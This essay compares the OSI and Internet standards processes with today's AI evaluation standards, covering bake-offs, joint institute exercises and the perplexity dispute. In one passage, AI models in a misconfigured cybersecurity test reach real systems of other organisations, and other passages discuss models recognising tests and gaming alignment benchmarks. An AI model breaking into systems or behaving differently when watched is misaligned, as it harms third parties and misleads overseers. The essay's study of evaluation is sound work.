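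Adding datagrams to the reference model took longer. In July 1981 Lyman Chapin, an American engineer, circulated *Connectionless Data Transmission Survey/Tutorial* to interested US organisations and gave them until 1 September to comment. A revised version would then go to an ANSI committee, which had to approve it before it could go to the international level. Nine years after the meeting in Washington, ISO (1987) published an addendum that described connections and connectionless transmission as "complementary concepts".

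Larmouth writes that everyone who attended ISO meetings knew the saying "If you can't agree, make it optional, or better still, another Standard!" Groups in the United States, Europe and the Pacific then had to write "functional profiles", which selected from the options, and so reopened many of the choices the original committees had avoided. A committee on AI evaluation could end a dispute over the number of attempts per task in the same way, by permitting every number a member wanted, but the scores would be no easier to compare.

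### How the Internet's engineers approved a specification

Internet standards also went through stages, but the conditions for moving up were different. Chapin, by then chair of the IAB, the board that oversaw Internet standards, set out the rules in *The Internet Standards Process* (1992). An author posted a draft that anyone could read for free, and a working group debated it, largely by e-mail. The group needed rough consensus, which Dave Crocker, who helped to manage the IETF in the early 1990s, defines in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026) as "strongly dominant agreement". With the IAB's approval, the draft became a proposed standard and stayed one for at least six months. To move up again, it needed at least two independent implementations that worked together. After at least four more months of use, it could become a full standard.

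The designers of the Point-to-Point Protocol, which lets a computer join the Internet over a telephone line, first published it in 1989. They released a revised version as a proposed standard in May 1992, and it became a full standard in July 1994. That took about five years, no faster than the OSI reference model, but in this case manufacturers could build products from the text, which was free, while the working group was still correcting it.

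Engineers also used code to argue for proposals that had no official status yet. In 1992 Bob Hinden and Dave Crocker proposed a way to give the Internet longer addresses. Hinden reported that a trial implementation in a widely used version of Unix took 400 lines of new code, about 100 changes to existing code, and less than a week (slides reproduced in Davies, Clark and Legare, 1992, *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force*).

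### The revolt of July 1992

The Internet was growing so fast that it needed longer addresses. Its 32-bit format allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, but organisations received them in large blocks and left many unused. The tables that routers use to find each network were also getting too big. A study group called ROAD worked on both problems for four months. The IESG, the committee that managed the IETF's work, then recommended another six months of analysis.

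At a meeting in Kobe, Japan, in June 1992, the IAB chose OSI's datagram protocol, CLNP, which had 160-bit addresses, as the basis for the next version of IP. Chapin (1992), in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group*, announced the decision on 1 July and insisted that it did not mean adopting OSI, because the new protocol would work inside the existing TCP/IP architecture. He admitted that the decision went against the Internet's tradition of letting the right choice emerge from deployment and experiment, but he feared that this time the Internet would "drown in its own explosive success" first. Eleven years earlier, Chapin had been trying to get datagrams into OSI.

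Steve Deering (1992), an engineer at Xerox, replied the next day under the subject line "IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake". He thought CLNP's addresses were too long and its format was slow to process. In his view, every machine would need a new set of protocols alongside the old ones, and the Internet would gain only bigger addresses. He also called the decision "undemocratic and closed". Deering had been in the ROAD group himself, but only because he had learned of it by accident.

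The IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, less than two weeks later, with a record 687 attendees. Paul Tsuchiya, who had a rival design, told them that stopgaps could put off the crisis for longer than the IAB assumed, so it was worth waiting for something better. David Clark of MIT, who had chaired the IAB for most of the 1980s, showed the slide that made the meeting famous: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The slide has since become a creed, but Clark expressed more doubt in his talk than it suggests. He went on to list what the community was bad at, including "Setting long-term direction", and asked how its processes could grow to match its size.

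The IAB gave way, and the final decision on standards passed to the IESG, according to Steve Crocker (1993) in *Poised Report*. Dave Crocker (2003), in *The Kobe "revolution"*, later called this "impressively mild" for a revolution, since authority had moved down only one level. In November 1992, Gross and Almquist (1992) reported in *ROAD* that the biggest problem was "having too many possible solutions rather than too few". The engineers did not define the replacement, IP version 6, until 1996. Tsuchiya was right about the time available, because the central pool of old addresses lasted until 2011.

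It is harder to say how far hostility to OSI explains the revolt. The two camps had been rude about each other for years. When ANSI voted against the reference model in 1982, the founder of an American users' group said it was "like a vote against apple pie and motherhood". The Internet engineer Marshall Rose called OSI technology "ugly" in a 1990 textbook. In *XEROX/PUP and Commercialization* (2012), Noel Chiappa remembers laughing until he coughed at Rose's anti-OSI speech to the IETF, and then noticing the face of a colleague who had worked on OSI.

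Russell thinks this prejudice led the engineers to reject good ideas because they came from OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), replying to Russell's article on a mailing list, called that a "gross mischaracterization". He said that CLNP had a reasonable chance until the IAB chose it too early, and that the anger was about the IAB's authority. Deering's message supports Crocker on the procedure, and most of Deering's technical objections would have applied wherever the protocol came from. But Deering also shared a colleague's worry about who would control changes to CLNP, and Hinden's slides listed the absence of "Issues of Protocol Ownership" as an advantage of his own scheme. The engineers' reluctance to depend on ISO was partly a judgement about ISO and partly a dislike of it.

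### Which process was more open

Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness, contrary to the usual story of a closed bureaucracy against an open community of engineers. In the OSI meetings, IBM's representatives exploited disputes among the other delegates so well that John Day, a member of the US delegation, said they "played them like a violin". Delegates even argued over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". Public money, meanwhile, protected ARPA's small group of contractors from such politics. Craig Partridge adds in *This Review is for Everyone* that the IETF was at first by invitation only.

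Dave Crocker has two main objections to Russell's account. The first is that although ARPA funded the work centrally and sometimes intervened at important moments, day-to-day decisions depended on agreement among very independent people. The second is that OSI was less open than Russell suggests. Its documents cost money and its meetings were long, occasional and restricted, while anyone could read the Internet's specifications and, from about 1987, help write them. Crocker thinks the most important difference was how each side handled a long list of demands. OSI's engineers tried to satisfy everyone's list and produced something huge and late, while the Internet's engineers looked for what the lists had in common and delivered that first.

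Russell and Crocker are partly talking about different kinds of openness. OSI gave governments, telephone authorities and manufacturers a formal say, while the Internet let individuals read the documents and join the discussion if they had the time and skill. Crocker exaggerates when he writes that OSI decided by unanimity, since the reference model passed with two votes against. But his claim is nearly true for large members, because ISO delayed a standard that had 22 votes in favour to satisfy one of the two members that had opposed it. His contrast between the two lists fits the transport classes very well.

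### When a committee beats the market

In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner largely favored committees as a way to choose standards. They compared a committee, where companies negotiate before committing themselves, with a market, where one company goes ahead and hopes the others will follow. They also studied a hybrid, in which companies negotiate but can walk out and act alone.

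The two railway companies from earlier illustrate the model. As before, a shared gauge brings gains of 2 and 1, and different gauges bring nothing. Suppose the companies have one round to agree on a gauge, and if they fail, each must lay its track without knowing what the other will do. Each then does best to choose its own gauge two times in three, for an average gain of only 0.67.

In a committee, each of two companies can insist on its own standard or concede in a given round, and they reach agreement if exactly one concedes. In equilibrium, each insists 80% of the time. In a market, each can lay track immediately or wait. If only one lays track, the other follows, but if both do, they end up with two gauges. Here each lays track immediately 57% of the time. In the hybrid, each can insist, concede, or leave the meeting and start building.

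| Procedure | Same gauge after the round | Different gauges in the end | Average gain for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 49% | 43% | 0.86 |
| Committee | 32% | 38% | 0.93 |
| Hybrid | 57% | 35% | 0.97 |

The committee is slower than the market, but it produces a common standard more often because companies that disagree in a meeting can still resolve the conflict. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee was better even after accounting for the delay. A hybrid of the two did better still, because if one company starts to build while the other is holding out in the meeting, the holdout does best to follow, which ends the stalemate.

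OSI's delegates agreed to approve both competing standards, an outcome the model leaves out. The committee counted this as success, but users were left with incompatible equipment. The model also assumes that everyone loses when standards differ, which was true of networks but may not be true of AI evaluations. Suppose that two developers each have a test that favors their own AI model, and that each gains 1.5 if both tests stay in use. Conceding brings only 1, so neither will concede, in a committee or in a market. Someone outside would have to reduce the gain from keeping both tests, for example a regulator that refused to accept incomparable results.

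The model also helps explain why the IETF later slowed down. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Timothy Simcoe (2012) found that its proposals slowed considerably between 1993 and 2003, when the Internet became a business. He used e-mail addresses to estimate how many of the participants came from companies, a measure he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial participation went with delays mainly in proposals meant to become standards, rather than in informational documents, where companies had less to fight over. If the IETF's rules had been the source of its speed, they should have kept it fast. Crocker, who admires those rules, concedes that most Internet work now also takes years.

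### Europe's missed deadline

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, has had much the same trouble as OSI, but with a law depending on its work. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 their technical boards shortened the procedure. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the usual second vote. The first of the standards, EN 18286, still entered into force more than 17 months after the deadline and ten weeks after the date the Act had originally set for most of its rules on high-risk systems. The Commission had already proposed postponing those rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

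Like the IAB in 1992, the technical boards faced a deadline that the normal process could not meet. The IAB's members lost their authority when they cut the process short, even though the emergency was real. CEN and CENELEC could not lose theirs so easily, because companies that want the legal benefit of a harmonised standard cannot get it elsewhere.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was written differently and much faster. Nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment on the drafts, but a small team of independent experts decided what went into them. They started in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late. The work went faster partly because the experts let developers choose their own evaluations instead of specifying them in the Code.

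### What people inside AI standards work report

ISO publishes little about who drafts its standards, and nobody keeps a public record of who adopts them, so Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. They chose them to include members of standards bodies, people in rival organisations, and users of standards in government and business. One interviewee warned that to some standards-makers "everything looks like a nail" for ISO to hammer. The sample can show which problems recur but not how common they are. Roberts and Ziosi used fairness in language models as their case study, where people also disagree about values, so they may have found more conflict than a study of cybersecurity tests would.

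The interviewees said that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months. This is quicker than OSI, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Some thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions the others had nearly settled. One estimated that a new participant needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures.

Formal openness has not given everyone equal influence in SC 42. It had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but poorer countries sent small delegations and often abstained. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with people from civil society who struggle to find five hours. Because each country has one vote, a multinational can also place its experts in several national committees. The skill IBM showed in the OSI meetings would be useful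 in SC 42 too.

Adoption was low, though ISO/IEC 42001 was one of the exceptions. Interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of documents, many of them overlapping, from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes. They also doubted the value of certifying a model that might change soon afterwards. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should leave the newest technical problems to faster organisations.

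Some frontier developers hardly take part in the formal standards bodies. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from them, with no tradition of such work and little reason to learn it, since its products work without a common standard. Cerf also left the international committees, but he did so to build a network that needed a shared protocol.

### Whether AI developers resemble the early Internet group

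Frontier AI developers seem similar to ARPA's contractors in some ways. There are few of them, they understand the technology better than any committee does, and they can try a new test the day someone thinks of it.

But the contractors had one main sponsor and used the network they were building. If a protocol was bad, their own files and messages failed to arrive. Frontier developers compete for customers, and the choice of a test can affect when a model goes on sale and how safe it appears. That makes them more like OSI's delegates. Day recalled that everyone in the OSI meetings knew that the lines between layers "determined money in somebody's pocket". Some of the developers' documents also resemble OSI's. The Frontier Model Forum's reports leave most choices to each company, much as SC 16 did with the transport classes.

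The government institutes that test AI models are a better match for the early Internet group. They are publicly funded, run evaluations themselves and don't sell models. They finished their first joint guidance in the same year as the NIST draft it was based on, which is very fast compared with ISO. But they depend on developers for access to the models, whereas ARPA's contractors could change any machine on their network that they needed to.

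## Working code as proof, and what could prove an AI evaluation

The Internet's engineers trusted running code because anyone can see whether a protocol does its job. If a company in California and a university in Norway each write a program from the same specification, and the two programs can exchange a file, the specification was clear enough for strangers to read it the same way. If the file doesn't arrive, the fault lies in one of the programs or in the specification, and the engineers can find it by examining the packets. An AI evaluation produces a score, and it is hard to tell from the score alone whether it is right.

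### What the test events proved

The people who wrote the first TCP programs tested them against each other at events they called bake-offs. In January 1979 they brought six implementations to the Information Sciences Institute in Marina del Rey, California, and tried to connect all 15 pairs. Jon Postel, who edited the Internet's specifications, later published the scoring. A team got one point for connecting its program to itself, two for connecting to another team's, and ten for handling a "Kamikaze" packet, which combined requests to open and close a connection. Postel recalled that in those years a failed test was as likely to lead to a change in the specification as in the program.

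A decade later, when many more companies sold TCP/IP products, the Interop trade show served a similar purpose in public. Dan Lynch, who had worked on the ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP, organised it. At the first exhibition, in September 1988, about 50 companies connected their products to a shared network, and some 5,000 engineers came to see whether the products worked together. Exhibitors had a strong reason to fix faults before the show opened, because customers could try the connections between stands themselves.

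Running code was excellent evidence that two programs could exchange data, but much weaker evidence of what thousands of them would do to a network they shared. In October 1986, traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The TCP programs could all exchange data, but when the network filled up, they re-sent packets that were merely late, which filled it further. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, worked out a remedy that reached users in 1988. A bake-off between six programs was unlikely to have found this fault, because it took many machines under heavy load to produce it.

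The IETF required two interoperable implementations, and they had to be independent because products built on the same code will interoperate even if that code implements the specification incorrectly. By 1996 the written rules also applied this test to every option, and any option not shown to work in two independent implementations had to be removed. This tended to reduce the number of options, whereas ISO's committees had added options to settle disputes.

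### How OSI's backers tested products

OSI's backers tested products too. The US National Bureau of Standards and a group of manufacturers and users set up OSINET, a test network that ran over a commercial X.25 service. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* describes two kinds of test on it. In conformance testing, which checks a product against the text of a standard, a manufacturer booked a time, connected to a gateway at the Bureau and ran the tests for its product. In interoperability testing, which was much like a bake-off, two manufacturers connected their products over OSINET and tested them against each other.

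Conformance testing can find faults that connecting two products would not reveal. The tester can send rare or malformed messages and catch a mistake that both products share. But a conformance certificate could not guarantee that two products would work together, because products built to OSI's incompatible transport classes could all pass.

The Bureau's tests also covered only the lower four layers, apart from separate tests for file transfer. Customers bought networks for applications such as e-mail, which ran above those layers, and some wanted tests of all seven. The Bureau made clear it would not provide them. It passed its test technology to a new non-profit organisation, the Corporation for Open Systems (COS), which was to develop tests for every layer.

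The trade press welcomed COS in early 1986, but critics soon complained that it had turned down test tools Europeans had already built and that it kept changing its membership rules. In June 1987 the magazine Data Communications reported that COS had chosen TCP/IP for its own internal network because its computer supplier, Sun Microsystems, did not yet support OSI. "I realize it may look bad," a COS researcher said, adding that COS planned to migrate. For a buyer in 1987, COS's choice was probably better evidence about OSI than a certificate would have been.

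### Test software that anyone can run

Suppose a laboratory reports that a model solved 20% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. The laboratory can easily show that the test software ran. With more work, it may be able to show that another laboratory would get a similar score from the same model. But a regulator mostly wants to know whether a model with that score will help someone break into a hospital's network, and neither demonstration settles that.

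AI evaluation comes closest to the Internet's early practice in its software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its test framework, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to download and modify. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and records what happened, so evaluators can run the same benchmark on models from different developers with few changes. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, moved its tests from its own software to Inspect. Singapore has a similar package, Moonshot.

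AISI has since published a playbook on the rest of its test equipment, arranged in five layers. Researchers can adopt individual components, and AISI points out that outside contributors have already extended Inspect. However, there is no reliable count of Inspect's users. Inspect's influence also differs from a standard's, because two laboratories can both use it and run entirely different tests.

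A program can also run without errors and still run the wrong test. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had connected some of its cybersecurity evaluations to the open internet. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, and in four cases they got into real systems belonging to other organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search missed a further set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR, and these contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

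A missing connection stopped the demonstration at Interop, but an extra connection in Anthropic's case let the tests continue. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

### Getting the same score in two laboratories

The government institutes have tried to reproduce each other's results in a series of joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it was given. They found that small differences in method, and in how each team got the best performance from the model, could affect the results.

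Singapore led a second exercise, which tested whether two downloadable models behaved as safely in other languages as in English. The participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and had both people and a language model mark the answers. The automatic marking varied in reliability. They concluded that they needed translations better suited to each culture, more thorough checks on the instructions for the AI marker, and clearer guidelines for the human markers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes were more interested in problems of method than in the scores because testing agents was so new.

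These exercises resemble bake-offs, where several teams try the same thing and look for the reasons when their results differ. The institutes' network drew on its members' work for *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the guidance it finished in July 2026. Under this guidance, laboratories comparing models should always mark answers in the same way but may vary the prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a low score would then reflect the prompt more than the model.

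The guidance is mostly about recording the choices that affect a score. Evaluators should note how many attempts they allowed, how much reasoning the model could do before answering, and whether its safeguards were on. They should also note which company ran the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers. Some variation remains even when evaluators set the "temperature", which controls randomness in the model's word choice, to zero. One cause is how a provider's machines group requests.

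Chance can explain a large disagreement between two laboratories' scores. The guidance suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune to the questions they report on. Evaluators with a very large benchmark can divide it differently. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves about 25 for the final score. If the model can solve half of all such tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points. Two laboratories that drew separate sets of 25 tasks could easily report 40% and 56% without either having made a mistake. They would need many more tasks to tell whether a gap like this came from chance or from a difference in method.

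The guidance covers only part of what regulators need. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of whether people do better with a model's help. It mostly leaves agents to other documents, though AISI names them as a priority for the network's next work. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the institutes have agreed on much more about how to produce a score than about what to conclude from it.

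Secrecy makes AI evaluations harder to reproduce. Anyone could read the Internet's specifications, and publishing them did no harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. But it accepts that they should withhold some material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Those questions could help an attacker, and a developer's model might learn the answers in training, which would make a high score mean little. Outsiders therefore have to take the results of some of the most important tests partly on trust.

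### Why a good score may not mean a safe model

Some harms are too rare for a test to find. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about three million trials. A product used 100 million times a day would produce about 100 such failures in that day. Testers can shorten the search by looking where they expect trouble, but then the result depends on how good their guesses are.

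Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, or that nobody found the right prompt, tools or amount of computation to bring it out. A standard could hold the effort constant, for example by allowing every model the same computation per task. That would make scores easier to compare, but criminals could use more computation than the test allowed. Protocol designers seldom had to choose between a test that was easy to repeat and one that resembled real use.

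Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, whereas a language model may learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it. Some models write that they suspect a test, and evaluators should report this under the network's guidance. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and how to measure this is an open research question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

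METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can accept a company's conclusion without accepting its evidence. METR (2026) examined a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

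The August report raised a similar problem about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's review of the internal report was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but did not redact anything.

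The doubt about detecting a higher risk matters because a pass is good evidence only if the test reliably fails faulty or dangerous systems. As an invented example, suppose that one network program in ten is faulty, and that a bake-off passes 95% of sound programs but only 1% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.1%. Now suppose that one AI model in ten is dangerous, and that an evaluation passes 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 9.5%.

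More access helps, but it hasn't made the evidence easy to interpret. In November METR published a second set of findings on automated research, this time based on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concludes that catastrophic risk was low, but also that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it, whereas visitors to Interop could see the evidence and tell what it showed.

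Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training made it safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Practice may not solve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

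### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids many of these difficulties: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if four words had been equally likely. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

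*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, and publishes OpenAI's own figures as a start. Under this proposal, developers would adopt common limits based partly on loss, and would not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity has some of the appeal of running code because a computer calculates it from the text and the model's predictions. Nobody has to mark answers, and there is little room to argue about whether the testers tried hard enough.

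But the developers' figures are not yet comparable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks the measure is useful, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens, the words or pieces of words it predicts. For example, if one model's tokens average four characters and take 2 bits each to encode, while another's average five characters and take 2.5 bits, both models need half a bit per character. They predict equally well, but their perplexities per token are 4 and about 5.7. Developers could fix much of this by measuring per character on the same unpublished text, perhaps one held by a neutral body.

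It would be harder to deal with the objection that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve. He pointed out, however, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. They compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

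| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's view, loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

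In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the gap using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

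Perplexity may therefore be a good standard for measuring one part of training but a poor one for measuring danger. Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors inside the companies check the numbers. His measures are closer than loss to what people worry about, but they bring back the problems of effort, interpretation and access that made perplexity attractive.

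### What shared code can still settle

Someone who favours the Internet's approach could fairly reply that committees cannot prove that a score predicts harm either, and that shared code at least exposes a vague standard quickly. A committee can write that evaluators should allow "a reasonable number of attempts", but a programmer has to choose a specific number. If two institutes choose different numbers, their scores may differ on the first joint run, and they can check the logs to find out why. The dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about what counted as acting autonomously over long periods. Anyone writing a test for that would have had to define it first.

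The perplexity dispute supports this reply better than the joint exercises do. Pachocki published his figures on 22 November. Ivanov had tested the idea on other models by 30 November, and Kaplan answered with Anthropic's data four days later. In under two weeks, less time than OSI's committees took to circulate a ballot, people who disagreed about policy had found a specific weakness in a proposed standard and measured it.

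Shared code can also hide mistakes. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. If ten laboratories run the same flawed test code, their results will probably agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The IETF guarded against this by insisting on independent implementations. Evaluators could do the same by having two teams independently build a test from the same written description, then comparing one model's scores on both versions. A large gap would mean that the description was too vague or that one team had made an error.

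A standards body could require this before approving a test method. It would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it would establish that the method was clear and repeatable. To find out whether the scores predicted harm, regulators would have to track the models after deployment and compare their test results with the incidents they later caused. That would take longer than a week at Interop and would depend on companies reporting incidents honestly.

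## Network effects, the installed base and lock-in

TCP/IP gained its first users because it had working code, and those users gave other people a reason to join. This is a network effect, in which a system becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A standard's installed base is the set of systems already using it. A market is locked in when the installed base is so large that newcomers choose the same standard even if they would prefer another design. If AI evaluations work like this, the first test that developers use widely could become the standard whether or not it is good.

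### How an early lead beats a better design

Economists worked out the basic theory while OSI and TCP/IP were still competing. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Brian Arthur (1983) assumed that each newcomer values a technology at *a* + *bn*, where *a* is the technology's own merit, *n* is the number of existing users and *b* is the bonus each of them adds. The newcomer picks the technology with the higher value.

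Suppose standard A has a merit of 10, standard B has a merit of 14, and each existing user of a standard adds 0.01 to its value. If neither has any users, everyone chooses B. But if A already has 1,000 users, the next person gets 10 + 10 = 20 from A and only 14 from B, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. When A reaches 5,000 users, each of them gets 60, but they would have got 64 if all 5,000 had chosen B.

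Users want different things, so Arthur's model has two groups, whose members arrive in random order. Suppose engineers get 20 from A and 15 from B, managers get 9 from A and 20 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. B is better on average, by 17.5 to 14.5. At first, engineers choose A and managers choose B. But if A gets six adopters ahead, its lead is worth 12, which outweighs the managers' preference of 11 for B, so managers start choosing A too. If B gets three ahead, its lead is worth 6, which outweighs the engineers' preference of 5 for A, so engineers start choosing B.

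The lead goes up or down by one with each arrival until it reaches one of these limits, after which everybody makes the same choice. If each arrival is equally likely to be an engineer or a manager, A wins one time in three from an even start. With a head start of three adopters it wins two times in three, and with a head start of six it cannot lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives the general rule that lock-in happens when the lead exceeds the other group's preference divided by the bonus per adopter (here 11/2, or 5.5).

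Arthur also found that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A is 20 adopters ahead, a manager gets 29 more from A than from B, and an engineer gets 45 more. To rescue B, a government would have to cover those gaps, which grow by 2 with every new adopter. It could have changed the result cheaply at the start by paying for B's first few users.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who care about how big they expect each network to become. If they expect one supplier to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. In the late 1980s, governments and most large manufacturers expected OSI to win, which should have helped it. But a result is stable in the model only if the expectations come true, and OSI's backers could not fulfil them without products to sell.

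Lock-in is also less certain than the simple formula implies. Katz and Shapiro assume that each extra user adds less value than the one before, eventually almost nothing. A person who can already reach everyone they know gains little from another million strangers. Arthur accepts that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off.

### The Internet's growth from 1983 to 1995

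The fullest record of TCP/IP's installed base is the count of hosts, or computers with an Internet address. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) gives counts up to January 1992, taken at first from the official list and later with a program that collected names from every domain it could reach. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* (Zakon, 1998) continues the series.

| Date | Internet hosts |
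|---|---|
| August 1983 | 562 |
| October 1985 | 1,961 |
| December 1987 | 28,174 |
| January 1989 | 80,000 |
| January 1991 | 376,000 |
| January 1992 | 727,000 |
| January 1993 | 1,313,000 |
| January 1994 | 2,217,000 |
| January 1995 | 4,852,000 |

On these figures, the number of hosts doubled about every ten and a half months. Lottor regarded his counts as minimums because his program did not get data from about 800 of 17,000 domains. *Internet Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) lists 4.9 million hosts in 1995 by one definition and 1.0 million by a stricter one, though growth was fast by both.

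The number of Internet hosts had already grown sixteenfold in the four years to January 1993, before Mosaic, the first popular browser, came out, so the Web did not start this growth. That supports Landweber's view that the Internet had won early, at least among researchers.

The Internet's fast growth does not prove a network effect, since the US government was also paying for much of the network. A better test is whether the Internet pulled away from its rivals, and it did pull away from OSI. Zakon lists OSI networks in 25 countries in April 1992 and 31 by January 1993. The number was still 31 in July 1994, when his OSI figures stop. Between April 1992 and July 1994, the Internet went from 40 countries to 75.

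But the Internet was not the most widespread network when this began. UUCP, an older system for passing files and mail between Unix computers, reached 90 countries in April 1992 and was still ahead of the Internet in June 1996. The Internet had overtaken it by the following summer. The Internet offered much more than UUCP did, so merit evidently still mattered despite UUCP's head start.

Large companies also moved to TCP/IP more slowly than the host counts suggest. *The Battle Between Standards*, a 2003 conference paper by Maathuis and Smit, cites a survey of network traffic in multinationals. TCP/IP's share was 15% in 1989 and an estimated 18% in 1991, while OSI's went from 2% to 4%. Around four-fifths of the traffic used neither, so multinationals were not yet locked in to any standard that governments or researchers were promoting.

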